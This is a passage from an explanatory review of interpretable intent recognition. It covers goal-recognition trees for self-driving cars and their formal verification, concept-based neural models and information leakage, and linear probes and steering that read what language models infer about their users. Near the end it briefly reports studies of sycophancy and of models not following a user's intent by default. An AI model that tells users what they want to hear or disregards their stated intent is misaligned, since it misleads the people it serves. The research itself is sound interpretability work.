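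| Being in the correct lane for a goal never lowers its likelihood | All sites | Holds for 43 of 47 trees |
| If a stopped car would have to cross an oncoming car's lane to reach a goal, the oncoming car never lowers the goal's likelihood | All sites | Holds for 44 of 47 trees |

The counterexample for the straight-on lane is the car with the 20% posterior. It is 78 metres from its exit and angled slightly to the left, with a speed of zero and an acceleration of −1. Brewitt and colleagues think "turn left" is the better guess for such a car and conclude that their expectation was wrong. They conclude the same about the property about getting closer, because the model's confidence should fall when a driver who seemed about to turn stays in the same lane. In one of the failures across all sites, a car was in the wrong lane for a turn but was moving slowly, as a car about to turn would.

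These readings are sensible, but a solver returns one violation at a time, and one reasonable violation does not show that the others are reasonable. To check the others, the designer has to write the exception into the property and run the solver again. Brewitt and colleagues did something similar when they replaced "most likely" with "above 0.2".

That lower limit also depends on the priors. The car in the counterexample is at 0.2014, just above the limit, and with equal priors it would be at 0.05. If roadworks changed how many drivers went straight on, and the designer updated the priors to match, the proof would no longer apply, though rerunning it would take little computation.

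A proof also covers only the formula that the designer gave to the solver. For the property about oncoming traffic, the formula only compares an oncoming car at 20 metres with one at 100 metres, while the vehicle in front is 100 metres away, so the sentence in the table is broader than what was proved. Checking whether real drivers behave as the trees predict requires a test on recorded traffic.

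### The test at four junctions

Brewitt and colleagues used drone recordings from four German sites to compare GRIT with four other methods. The sites were the T-junction, a crossroads with marked lanes, an unmarked crossroads and a roundabout. The first method used only the priors, and the second was IGP2. The third was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent neural network that processes a car's positions in order and carries information from each step to the next. The fourth was a generative model, which used a neural network to sample 100 possible futures for a car and counted how many ended nearest to each exit.

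The LSTM had the highest predictive accuracy overall. GRIT was about as accurate at the T-junction and the marked crossroads, and slightly less accurate at the unmarked crossroads and the roundabout. Brewitt and colleagues suggest that the LSTM could extract information from the full trajectory that the nine features do not contain. The generative model was much less accurate than the others until the car had almost reached its goal. The LSTM was also the fastest, followed by GRIT, and only IGP2 was too slow to run in real time.

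IGP2 was less accurate than both GRIT and the LSTM, partly because real drivers, unlike the simulated ones, did not always keep to its list of manoeuvres. It could not find any plan that led to the driver's actual exit in 1.0% of samples at the roundabout, 1.3% at the T-junction, 7.0% at the unmarked crossroads and 10.1% at the marked one. IGP2 gives such an exit a probability of zero, however high its prior, whereas GRIT's smoothed counts never produce a zero. The comparison was slightly unfair to IGP2, which had one prior for each exit, while GRIT had one for each exit and manoeuvre.

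Brewitt and colleagues discarded all vehicles that reached none of the marked exits, which made the test easier than real driving for every method. For example, failing to predict that a driver would pull into a private driveway would not have counted as an error. They also trained and tested the trees at the same sites, so the results do not show how well GRIT would perform at a junction where it had not been trained.

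### Road users that the car cannot see

GRIT assumes that the self-driving car can see everything relevant nearby. In traffic, buildings and other vehicles can block its view, and another driver may be reacting to something the car can't see. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) extends IGP2 to handle this. Its algorithm, GOFI (Goal and Occluded Factor Inference), plans for every combination of a possible goal and a possible hidden road user, and infers both together.

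Suppose a driver approaching a junction is equally likely to turn or go straight on, and there is a 10% chance that a building hides an oncoming car. The driver stops with probability 0.9 if they are turning and a car is coming, and 0.05 otherwise. Seeing the driver stop raises the probability of a turn from 50% to 73%, and the probability of a hidden car from 10% to 51%. A recogniser that ignored hidden cars would leave the probability of a turn at 50% and give no reason to wait.

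Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenes, each with one hidden road user. In one scene, a driver slowed down for a stopped car around the corner and appeared to be preparing to turn. A version that inferred only goals assigned a high probability to the wrong goal there, while GOFI did not do so in any scene. When nothing was hidden, the simpler version was more accurate, because GOFI still assigned some probability to a hidden car. GOFI also requires a lot of computation. It needs eight plans for two goals and one blind spot, and the number doubles with each additional blind spot.

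*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) returns to decision trees with a system called OGRIT, which adds features that record whether something is out of view. A tree can test the speed of an oncoming car only after testing whether the relevant stretch of road is visible. The visibility test is often uninformative by itself, so an ordinary training procedure, which picks the most informative test at each point, would not choose it. OGRIT's procedure therefore evaluates the visibility test together with the test that follows it.

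OGRIT also uses one tree per goal type, such as leaving a roundabout, across all sites. It gives every goal the same prior probability, so an explanation from the tree doesn't need to mention priors, but the system can no longer use the fact that most drivers go straight on.

At the same four sites, OGRIT gave the true goal a higher average probability than a version of GRIT restricted to features that are never hidden, and did almost as well as a version of OGRIT with no information hidden. It took 26 milliseconds per inference. The LSTM again did best, and it kept its lead when the researchers trained all the learned models on seven other roundabouts and tested them on the one in Germany from the earlier study. For that test, OGRIT used only one feature, the angle between the car and the exit. The resulting tree is very easy to read but leaves out most of what the method offers.

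The solver proved two of three properties. At a junction with two possible goals, hiding the oncoming lane never makes OGRIT more certain. At one specified position on a roundabout, an exit known to be the fourth is never more likely than one whose number is hidden, since most drivers taking the fourth exit would be going back the way they came. The third property, which failed, was that when a car has stopped at a junction, turning across traffic should be more probable if the oncoming lane is hidden than if it is visibly empty. The solver found a counterexample in which another vehicle had stopped 8.5 metres ahead, which would explain why the car had stopped. GRIT's property about oncoming traffic already included an exception for this case.

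OGRIT still chooses from a fixed set of goal types. The paper proposes having it report "unknown" when all goals have low likelihoods. A planner's unscaled cost ratios could be used as a similar warning.

### Newer comparisons

The results at the four junctions are now mainly of historical interest, because the LSTM is no longer a strong baseline. In *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026), which predicts lane changes on two American motorways, an LSTM was 74.5% and 75.7% accurate, less than the paper's own network, which models how neighbouring vehicles interact. Newer networks are also less accurate on unfamiliar roads. In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on motorway traffic from Germany and Hong Kong. Its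 accuracy was 85.4% when they trained it for the dataset it was tested on and 71.9% when they tested it across datasets.

Trees can also beat an LSTM. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared an LSTM with LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Around motorway slip roads, the trees predicted 96.1% of cases correctly one second ahead and 81.2% three seconds ahead, compared with 87.0% and 70.6% for the LSTM. On straight roads, both scored above 99% at one second, but lane changes were so rare that a model that always predicted "no lane change" would have done so too. Shi and colleagues used a small LSTM and gave the trees about 100 carefully designed features. They did not test GRIT, and a lane change in the next few seconds is a much smaller goal than an exit.

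Their model is much less readable than GRIT, since no one can follow a prediction through that many trees. But Shi and colleagues kept some control over its behaviour by building rules into the training, for instance that more safe gaps in the traffic may never make a lane change less probable. Brewitt and colleagues had to check GRIT after training to see whether being in the correct lane for a goal ever lowered that goal's likelihood, and they found four trees in which it did. A rule of this kind would have prevented all four, including the case of the slow car in the wrong lane, which they thought GRIT had judged correctly.

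## Neural networks that infer intent through named concepts

GRIT's decision trees use nine measurements that people already understand, such as a car's speed. A neural network can take a whole map or video as input and find useful patterns in it, but it represents them as long lists of unnamed numbers. Some researchers therefore train networks to represent concepts, which are properties with names people understand, such as "critical victim in view". If the network bases its inference on these concepts, people can see why it made the inference without following the rest of the arithmetic.

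### Training on intents that nobody recorded

In the theory-of-mind model of Oguntola and colleagues, the belief module keeps a grid of the building. For every cell, the grid holds the probability of each type of block, such as a door or a victim. When the player sees a cell, the module sets the probability of what is there to one. After each step of about half a second, it moves every probability b slightly towards an even spread, to represent forgetting:

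new b = (b + 0.01) / (1 + 0.01 × number of block types)

With ten block types, the player's belief in a door they have just passed would fall from 100% to about 45% within five seconds. That seems too fast for a real player, but because the rule is written out, a designer can notice the problem and change the rule.

The desire module is a neural network that takes the grid as input and gives each cell a probability of being the player's destination. The action module is A*, a standard shortest-path search algorithm. It returns the first action on the route to the chosen cell, such as a left turn.

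A* makes the desire module hard to train. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Here the error would be the mismatch between the action from A* and the player's real action. But A* returns a discrete action, such as moving left or right. A tiny change in the destination probabilities usually leaves that action unchanged and occasionally switches it to another, so there is no usable gradient. Training the desire module directly on the correct intents was also impossible, because nobody had recorded what the players intended.

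Oguntola and colleagues solved this by running the action module in reverse:

p(z | b, a) ∝ p(a | b, z) × p(z | b)

Here z is the intent, b the player's beliefs and a the observed action. This is inverse planning with A* as the planner. The first term on the right is one if A* would start the route to z with action a, and zero otherwise. The second is the prior, which Oguntola and colleagues made inversely proportional to the distance to each door or victim the player believes is there.

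Suppose that to the player's left, a door is two cells away and a victim is four cells away, and that another door is three cells away to the right. Their prior weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/3. If the player turns left, the door on the right is ruled out, which leaves a probability of 67% for the door on the left and 33% for the victim.

A second neural network, the inverse action model, learns to make this calculation. Training has three steps:

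1. The belief module turns the recorded observations into grids. For each grid, the designers draw possible intents from the prior and use A* to compute the action that each would produce.
2. The inverse action model learns from these examples to recover the intent from the grid and the action.
3. The designers give the inverse action model the players' real actions, and the intents it returns become the training targets for the desire module. Where possible, the targets also take account of the place the player went to next.

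Once trained, the desire module needs only the grid, so it can predict an intent before the player acts on it. Its training targets depend on the assumptions that players take the shortest route and prefer nearby places. A designer who doubts an inference can therefore question these assumptions as well as the network.

### Giving names to a network's axes

The desire module's output shows where a player is heading, but not why. To add reasons, Oguntola and colleagues used concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin had developed for image recognition. It replaces one step in the middle of the network, where each input has become a list of numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with many axes. Concept whitening changes the coordinates in three ways:

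- It centres them, by subtracting the average point μ.
- It decorrelates them, by multiplying by a matrix W. Every coordinate then has the same spread, and none is correlated with another.
- It rotates them, by multiplying by a matrix Qᵀ, so that chosen axes respond to chosen concepts.

The new coordinates of a point z are therefore:

ẑ = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

Decorrelated points stay decorrelated when rotated, so the designers can choose the rotation that best fits their concepts. To find it, they collected examples of each concept. For "critical victim in view", these were the belief grids from every moment when the player could see a critical victim. The network learns to predict intents, and on every fifth pass through the data, the training procedure also adjusts the rotation, Q, so that each concept's examples score higher on that concept's axis. To explain a prediction, a designer reads the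 scores on the named axes.

These scores can leave out part of the reason for a prediction. A layer may have many more axes than there are concepts, and the unnamed axes also contribute to the prediction. This network also has shortcut connections that carry earlier information around the whitened layer to later layers, so a prediction could depend mostly on information that appears on none of the axes.

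The names can also be inexact, because whitening forces the axes to be uncorrelated, while the concepts they are named after are often correlated. In the rescue experiment, each player belonged to one of three groups given different instructions. Belonging to one group rules out the other two, so the groups are negatively correlated, and at most one of the three axes can match its group exactly.

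### The rescue experiment

Each Minecraft mission lasted ten minutes and had 34 victims. Ten were critical and died after five minutes if untreated. Treating one took 15 seconds and earned 30 points. The others survived until the end, and treating one took 7.5 seconds and earned 10 points. One group of players knew neither this trade-off nor the meaning of the beeps, another knew only the trade-off, and the last knew both.

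Every half-second, the model predicted the next room the player would enter or the next victim the player would treat. Oguntola and colleagues compared its most frequent prediction with where the player went. This assumes that players intended to go where they ended up, which is wrong for anyone who changed course on the way.

They defined ten concepts. Four divide the time on the mission clock, three identify the player's group, and three record whether a door or opening, a non-critical victim, or a critical victim is in view. They trained the model on 80% of the 75 missions and tested it on the rest. In one set of runs, they trained the whitened network from scratch, and in another they started from one they had already trained without whitening.

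| Named concepts | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, started from a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None (no whitening) | 73.0% | – |
| All ten | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| Seven (clock and view) | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| Three (view only) | 41.2% | 54.9% |

With all ten concepts, whitening raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, which Oguntola and colleagues attribute to the structure that the concepts impose on the network. This gain is uncertain because the tables give no error bars and the test set contains only 15 of the 75 missions. Each mission contains many predictions, but one player's decisions tend to resemble each other, so these predictions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

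The drop to 41.2% is difficult to explain. Whitening and rotation are reversible, so naming three axes instead of ten removes no information from the layer. The network may have been harder to train. The better results from a network that had already learned the task fit this explanation but don't prove it.

The largest gain also depended on the group labels, which came from the experimenters' knowledge of what they had told each player, not from the recordings. A system in use would have no such record, but it could still make predictions because the desire module's only input is the belief grid. The grid contains neither the player's instructions nor the time, so the axis for "does not know what the beeps mean" can respond only to indirect signs, such as which rooms the player has seen.

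Oguntola and colleagues suggest that if the model expects a player to walk past a door, and the strongest concept is that the player doesn't know what the beeps mean, the assistant could explain them. This would help if the concept's axis correctly identifies the players who don't know. The accuracy figures don't test that, because they measure only how well the model predicts a player's destination.

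The average scores on the named axes were mostly sensible. When the model predicted that a player was heading for a non-critical victim, the strongest concept was a non-critical victim in view. When it predicted a critical victim, the axes for times after five minutes were inactive, as expected, because all untreated critical victims were dead by then. Simple classifiers could identify the type of predicted destination from the scores in over 90% of cases, though this doesn't show that the scores caused the prediction.

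### Passing every prediction through concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept encoder turns the input into one score per named concept, and a label predictor predicts the label from those scores alone. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines the usual version as one that "predicts entirely through these concept probabilities". If the label predictor is a weighted sum, a person can read off how much each concept contributed to the prediction.

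The design also lets people correct the model while it is running. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes how an expert can replace a wrong concept score, after which the label predictor computes a new prediction. Suppose a kitchen assistant predicts whether a cook is making salad or stew by computing the log-odds of salad as 3 × (salad bowl out) − 3 × (pan out). It misidentifies a colander as a salad bowl, so it scores the bowl at 0.9 and the pan at 0.2. The log-odds are 2.1, which means an 89% probability of salad. When the cook sets the bowl's score to zero, the probability of salad falls to 35%, making stew the more likely dish.

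Cooks know what they are making, so they could also correct the goal directly, but correcting the concept is more useful to a designer because it helps locate the error. If correcting the concept scores produces the right goal, the error came from the camera. If the goal is still wrong, the error is in the weights or the choice of concepts.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from the input, while the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. Sequential training starts with the encoder and then trains the label predictor on the encoder's scores, errors included. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising:

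λ × concept error + prediction error

λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. When it is zero, the model is an ordinary network, and nothing in training ties its middle layer to the named concepts. Joint training can make the prediction more accurate, but it can also lead the encoder to put more information into a concept score than the concept's name suggests.

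### When a concept carries more than its name

Leakage occurs when concept scores contain unintended information that helps the prediction. It could explain why the earlier kitchen assistant's explanation cited the kale when its inference depended on the time of day.

Suppose the designer trains a bottleneck model jointly and provides a concept for kale but none for the time. This household puts kale in both its lunchtime salad and its evening stew, so a score based only on whether kale is present would do little to distinguish the dishes. However, the clock is visible to the camera, so the encoder may learn to score kale at 0.97 at lunchtime and 0.93 in the evening. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. If the label predictor computes the log-odds of salad as 100 × (kale − 0.95), it will give salad a probability of 88% at lunchtime and 12% in the evening.

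The cook sees "kale out" in both cases and cannot tell that the time determined which dish the model inferred. Interventions also stop working as they should. If the cook correctly confirms one evening that the kale is out, by setting its score to 1, the model wrongly raises the probability of salad to 99%.

Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the prediction from leakage about other concepts. They define both with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The kale score contains leaked information about the prediction if it reveals more about the dish than the actual presence of kale does, and about another concept if it reveals more than the presence of kale does about, for example, whether the pan is out.

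They show the problem with a small artificial task whose correct answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. An independently trained model with yes-or-no concepts gave scores for the first concept that closely followed whether it was present. With joint training and λ at 0.01, the scores followed the answer to the whole task more closely than the concept, so someone checking for the concept would have been reading the model's conclusion.

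### Finding leakage and limiting it

A designer can look for leakage by plotting concept scores, as in that example, or by measuring it. Parisini and colleagues propose one score for each kind of leakage, based on how far the mutual information exceeds what the true labels would give. Across models and datasets, these scores were better than earlier measures at predicting how well models responded to corrected concepts. The leakage scores are estimates and require true concept labels. A designer can also replace each concept score with its true yes-or-no value and see whether the predictions get worse. If the model uses the concepts as their names suggest, the predictions should improve or stay the same.

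The strictest remedy is a hard bottleneck, which trains the two parts independently and rounds every concept to yes or no before making a prediction, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.93 can't affect the result. Parisini and colleagues also trace leakage to too little weight on the concept labels, a label predictor of the wrong form, and concept representations that can hold too much information. The concept embedding model is an example of the last, because it represents each concept by a vector (a list of numbers) instead of one score. Such models often match the accuracy of unrestricted networks, but Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors also carried extra information about the prediction and about other concepts.

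A hard bottleneck can predict well only if its concepts cover everything relevant to the prediction. In the kitchen, it could not distinguish lunch from dinner until someone added a concept for the time of day. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that designers can rarely list every relevant concept, and that some leakage is necessary when concepts are missing. When he removed concepts from a dataset of bird species, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy than other models.

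He proposes allowing leakage but training the model to predict well when all its concepts are set to their true values. The extra information can then raise accuracy without making corrections harmful. In the kitchen example, training would penalise the label predictor for switching to "salad" whenever someone confirmed the kale.

This works better for corrections than for explanations. The cook would still see only "kale out" and would not learn about the clock. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with an incomplete set of concepts has this limit, whether or not it leaks. But a hard bottleneck's prediction follows entirely from the displayed concepts, even when it is wrong. An auditor who wants to know why the system inferred a goal may therefore find a fully explained wrong prediction more useful than a correct one that depends on hidden information.

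Another option is to store the extra information separately from the concepts. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) adds an unnamed list of numbers, called a residual, next to the concepts. Training penalises any mutual information between the two, so the network cannot copy the concepts into the residual and then ignore the originals. The concepts represent an agent's beliefs and are trained only on true labels, not on the reward, so training does not encourage the network to encode extra information in them.

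The method was tested on artificial agents in a simple game, where one agent must work out from the others' movements which of two landmarks is the target. Named beliefs raised the average reward from 1.89 to 2.21 for the agents hiding the target, and barely changed the result for their opponent. These are preliminary results from five training runs, without a comparison against whitening or an ordinary bottleneck. An auditor can also use the residual only to locate the unnamed information, not to learn what it means.

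### Intentions as concepts in Overcooked

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the intents themselves as concepts, whereas the concepts in the rescue experiment were possible reasons for an intent. The paper studies an agent that has to cook in Overcooked with a partner it has never worked with. Its networks output a probability for each of 44 predefined intentions, such as putting an onion in a particular pot.

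The training labels come from the game record. The partner's intention at each moment is labelled as whatever they next pick up, put down or deliver. As the paper acknowledges, this assumes that players don't change their minds on the way or press the wrong button. If a partner walks towards the onions and then turns back for a plate, the whole walk is labelled "plate".

The agent uses the predicted intentions to choose how to play. The researchers first trained ten artificial partner pairs with different habits, grouped those that worked well with each other's partners, and trained a specialist teammate for each group. They also trained one theory-of-mind network on each group and a global one on all the groups. During a game, the agent compares the intentions predicted by each group's network with those predicted by the global network. It adds up the differences over time and switches to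 the specialist for the group with the smallest total.

With new artificial partners, this method did at least as well as a single all-round teammate in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. The researchers did not test it with people, who are more likely to change their minds or press the wrong button.

Reducing the number of concepts mattered much less than in the rescue experiment. The researchers tried 11 and then 6 broader intentions, as well as the game's 6 basic actions. The average results were similar, with finer intentions slightly ahead. The concepts only have to distinguish the groups, and the specialist then chooses actions based on the state of the game. Good teamwork is therefore weak evidence that the inferred intentions are right, as in the maze test of Lin and colleagues.

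The named outputs let a designer see that the system predicts the partner will fetch an onion. They don't show why, because the recurrent networks that produce the 44 probabilities have no named intermediate steps. The choice of specialist is also hard to explain to a user, because the groups have no names and the choice depends on small differences summed over the whole game.

### Concepts for driver intention

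Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, built a concept bottleneck for video. It uses footage from a road-facing camera and a record of where the driver is looking to predict which of seven manoeuvres the driver is about to make, including turns, lane changes and stopping. Its 17 concepts are short explanations, such as "a left turn coming ahead" or a statement that the left lane is clear.

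Annotators watched 1,568 clips of 7 to 15 seconds and chose the explanations that fitted each manoeuvre. When the explanations were ambiguous, ten annotators voted. The labels therefore reflect the annotators' judgments of why the driver acted, which may differ from the driver's actual reasons.

The network that predicted manoeuvres best scored 74.8% without a bottleneck and 74.1% with one, a difference of about one clip in a test set of roughly 157. Another network fell from 72.5% to 67.0%. The explanations were much less accurate than the manoeuvre predictions. The best version, which groups similar features across frames before predicting the concepts, had an explanation accuracy of 31.2%. That measure may require every label for a clip to be right. But the F1 score, which balances missed explanations against false ones and gives credit for partly correct sets, was also only 49.1%.

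Karuppasamy and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on the explanations, in one of their networks:

| λ | Manoeuvre accuracy | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 71.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 74.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 28.3% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 30.0% |

The model predicts the manoeuvre only from the 17 concept scores. At λ = 0.1, almost three-quarters of its predictions were right, although its explanations were almost always wrong by this measure. The scores must therefore have carried information about the manoeuvre that was mostly unrelated to the concepts they were named after. This is consistent with leakage, and the model has several of the causes that Parisini and colleagues list: joint training, continuous scores and, at this setting, little weight on the concepts.

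The evidence is weaker at λ = 0.5, where the explanations are partly right, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. When Karuppasamy and colleagues shuffled the video frames, explanation accuracy fell more than manoeuvre accuracy. They did not measure leakage or test whether correcting an explanation improves the prediction. Until someone does, an explanation such as "a left turn coming ahead" may be true of the scene without being the reason for the prediction.

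Models from 2026 mostly use named information in other ways. *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes* (2026) turns sensor data into explicit facts about motion, the position of nearby vehicles and the risk of collision, which a separate program can use to predict intentions. A designer can check any of these facts against the recording. How well they explain a prediction depends on the program, because a list of correct inputs doesn't show which ones affected the result.

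*From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, 2026) links named variables into causal chains. The model identifies which variables contribute directly to a predicted lane change and which earlier factors influence them. Its average F1 score was above 95% in the last three seconds before the car crossed the lane marking. A car has often started to move across by then, so the model also attempts the harder task of predicting lane changes seven or eight seconds ahead.

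Explanations in free text don't need a fixed list of concepts. *Distilling What and Why* (2026) uses a video-capable large language model to write an explanation for each manoeuvre, then trains a smaller model to predict the manoeuvre and write the explanation. The smaller model predicted intentions better than models trained on the manoeuvre labels alone. But it doesn't have to base its prediction on the explanation it writes, and it has no concept scores for a user to correct.

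*Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) also uses the structure of a theory-of-mind model, for the passenger of a self-driving car. The system first infers the passenger's mental state from their requests and other signs of what they want, then derives a destination and a driving style (aggressive, standard or conservative). The mental state is an explicit prediction rather than free text, so a designer can check it separately from the driving style. It is also easier to verify than the intent of a driver in another car, because the system can ask the passenger.

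## Reading what a language model represents about its user

Unlike the systems described so far, a large language model has no part designed to infer intent. It learns to continue text, and anything it infers about its user is spread across its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each piece of text. Its user model is whatever those numbers represent about the user, such as age, knowledge or goals. Researchers read it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations.

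### How a linear probe works

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. The designer collects conversations and labels each one with the property of interest, for instance whether the user is in a hurry.
2. The language model processes each conversation, and the designer records its activations at one layer and one position, often the last one before the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, this gives 4,096 numbers per conversation.
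3. A classifier learns to predict the label from these numbers. The language model itself does not change.
4. The designer tests the classifier on conversations that were not used to train it.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

P(property | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Suppose a kitchen assistant had only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and a probe for "the cook is in a hurry" had weights 2 and −1, with b at zero. The sum would be 2.5, giving a probability of 92%. The weights can also be seen as a direction in the space of activations. The further a conversation's activations lie in that direction, the more probable the property.

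### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself while relying little on the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

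A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have memorised most of what it got right. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer to ten units, it kept its accuracy and its selectivity rose to 16.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used the activations or a shortcut. Low selectivity therefore does not prove that the property is missing from the activations.

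Control tasks can mislead because they assume that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. Activations can help if, for example, they make each word easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) attributes a contradiction in its results to this assumption. It tested a different kind of probe, which looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random labels, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

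The control also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have scored well by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning the model was, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. For probes of intent, the most likely shortcut is the user's wording. If every hurried cook in the training data wrote "quick", the probe may have learned to detect that word, and the best check is to test it on phrasings absent from that data.

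Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. The activations might encode the cook's hurry while the model still recommends a three-hour stew. To find out whether the information affects the reply, researchers intervene on it, often by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model writes. This is called steering. In the example, subtracting half of the weights changes the activations to 0.5 and 1.0 and lowers the probe's estimate from 92% to 50%. There is evidence that the model uses the information if the recipes it recommends then take longer to cook, and if cooking times increase more than they do after a random change of the same size to the activations. The drop in the probe's estimate is not evidence of this, because it follows from the arithmetic.

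In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched conversations with and without indirect demographic cues in five models. An internal signal of the cue correlated with how much the recommendations changed, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal often reduced the cue's influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. But whether they could remove one cue's influence without affecting the others depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

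### TalkTuner, a dashboard for the user model

TalkTuner, a 2024 prototype, was an early attempt to show users what probes find. Its probes read how LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot, represented the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. None of these is a goal, but the project included every step from training the probes to watching people use the prototype.

Real conversations rarely come with reliable labels for the user's traits, so the designers had language models play users with assigned traits. They trained two sets of linear probes. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot begins to state the user's trait, and recorded the activations at the end of it. For the control probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the chatbot would normally reply.

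The reading probes were slightly more accurate on held-out conversations, at 94% to 98% depending on the attribute, compared with 91% to 96% for the control probes. The control probes worked better, however, when the designers used the probes' weights to steer the chatbot. On 30 questions per attribute, they changed the answers as intended 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 80% to 93% for the reading probes. With so few questions, the lowest scores differ by only four answers. The control probes probably steered better because they use the state from which the chatbot replies, while the sentence added for the reading probes prompts it to work out the trait.

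The dashboard sits next to the chat and shows the chatbot's current estimate of each attribute, with a confidence level that changes during the conversation. Users can also pin an attribute to a value. The system then steers every later reply toward that value, even if the conversation points to a different one. Someone planning a holiday could pin socioeconomic status to "low", then to "high", and see whether the suggestions change.

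Nineteen people tried the system on everyday tasks, using an ordinary chat window, a read-only dashboard, and a dashboard with controls. After six exchanges, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. That is well below the probes' scores on held-out conversations, which came from the same artificial source as the training data. Participants valued seeing the user model. It helped them notice biased answers, and the controls made them feel more in charge. Some were also uncomfortable that a chatbot was inferring who they were. The chatbot makes these inferences with or without a dashboard, but the dashboard made people aware of them.

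Chen, Wu and colleagues, from the same group, later found similar linear directions in several other open chatbots (*What Kind of User Are You?*), so the user model is not unique to LLaMa2Chat-13B.

### From who users are to what they want

Two people of the same age and education can describe the same bad day at work for different reasons, one to get advice and the other to get sympathy. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) trained probes for nine assumptions that a model might make about a user, including whether the user is seeking emotional support. Language models supplied the labels. A probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUC was between 0.81 and 0.85 for a model with 70 billion parameters and between 0.72 and 0.81 for one with 8 billion.

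To check the probes, the researchers took 300 prompts and added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged each assumption. The scores moved in the expected direction for 61 of the 63 probes. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the added sentence names the assumption and a probe could react to its words. Steering provides better evidence, because the model became less sycophantic, meaning less likely to tell users what they want to hear, when the researchers used the probes to shift its assumptions.

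### Intent that a model represents but does not follow

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tests more strictly whether a probe detects intent or wording. In its 120 messages, people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. The sentence that presents the object is identical in both versions, and only the sentence before it reveals what the sender wants. Each intent has eight phrasings. The probe was trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on the eighth, and this was repeated until every pair had been tested.

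A classifier based only on which words each message contained scored 48%, no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. Probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 61%. The probe also reached 100% in five other models, from four families in all. It did nearly as well in two models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so they must have learned to represent this distinction from ordinary text.

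The probe might have detected only whether a message made a request, since asking for criticism is a request and sharing with pride is not. Kwon therefore rewrote the messages so that both versions made a request, either for celebration or for bluntness. The probe still scored between 90% and 100% in four models. In another version, the sender never stated the intent, and the model had to infer it from what the object was, such as a birthday present or part of a portfolio. The probe's accuracy was between 87% and 95%, but the words alone now gave 65%, which makes this result weaker evidence that the probe detects intent.

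The replies followed the intent less reliably. When someone wanted recognition, Kwon counted a reply as following that intent if it offered no feedback. He then steered each model towards "recognise" and measured again.

| Model | Intent honoured by default | Intent honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
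| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

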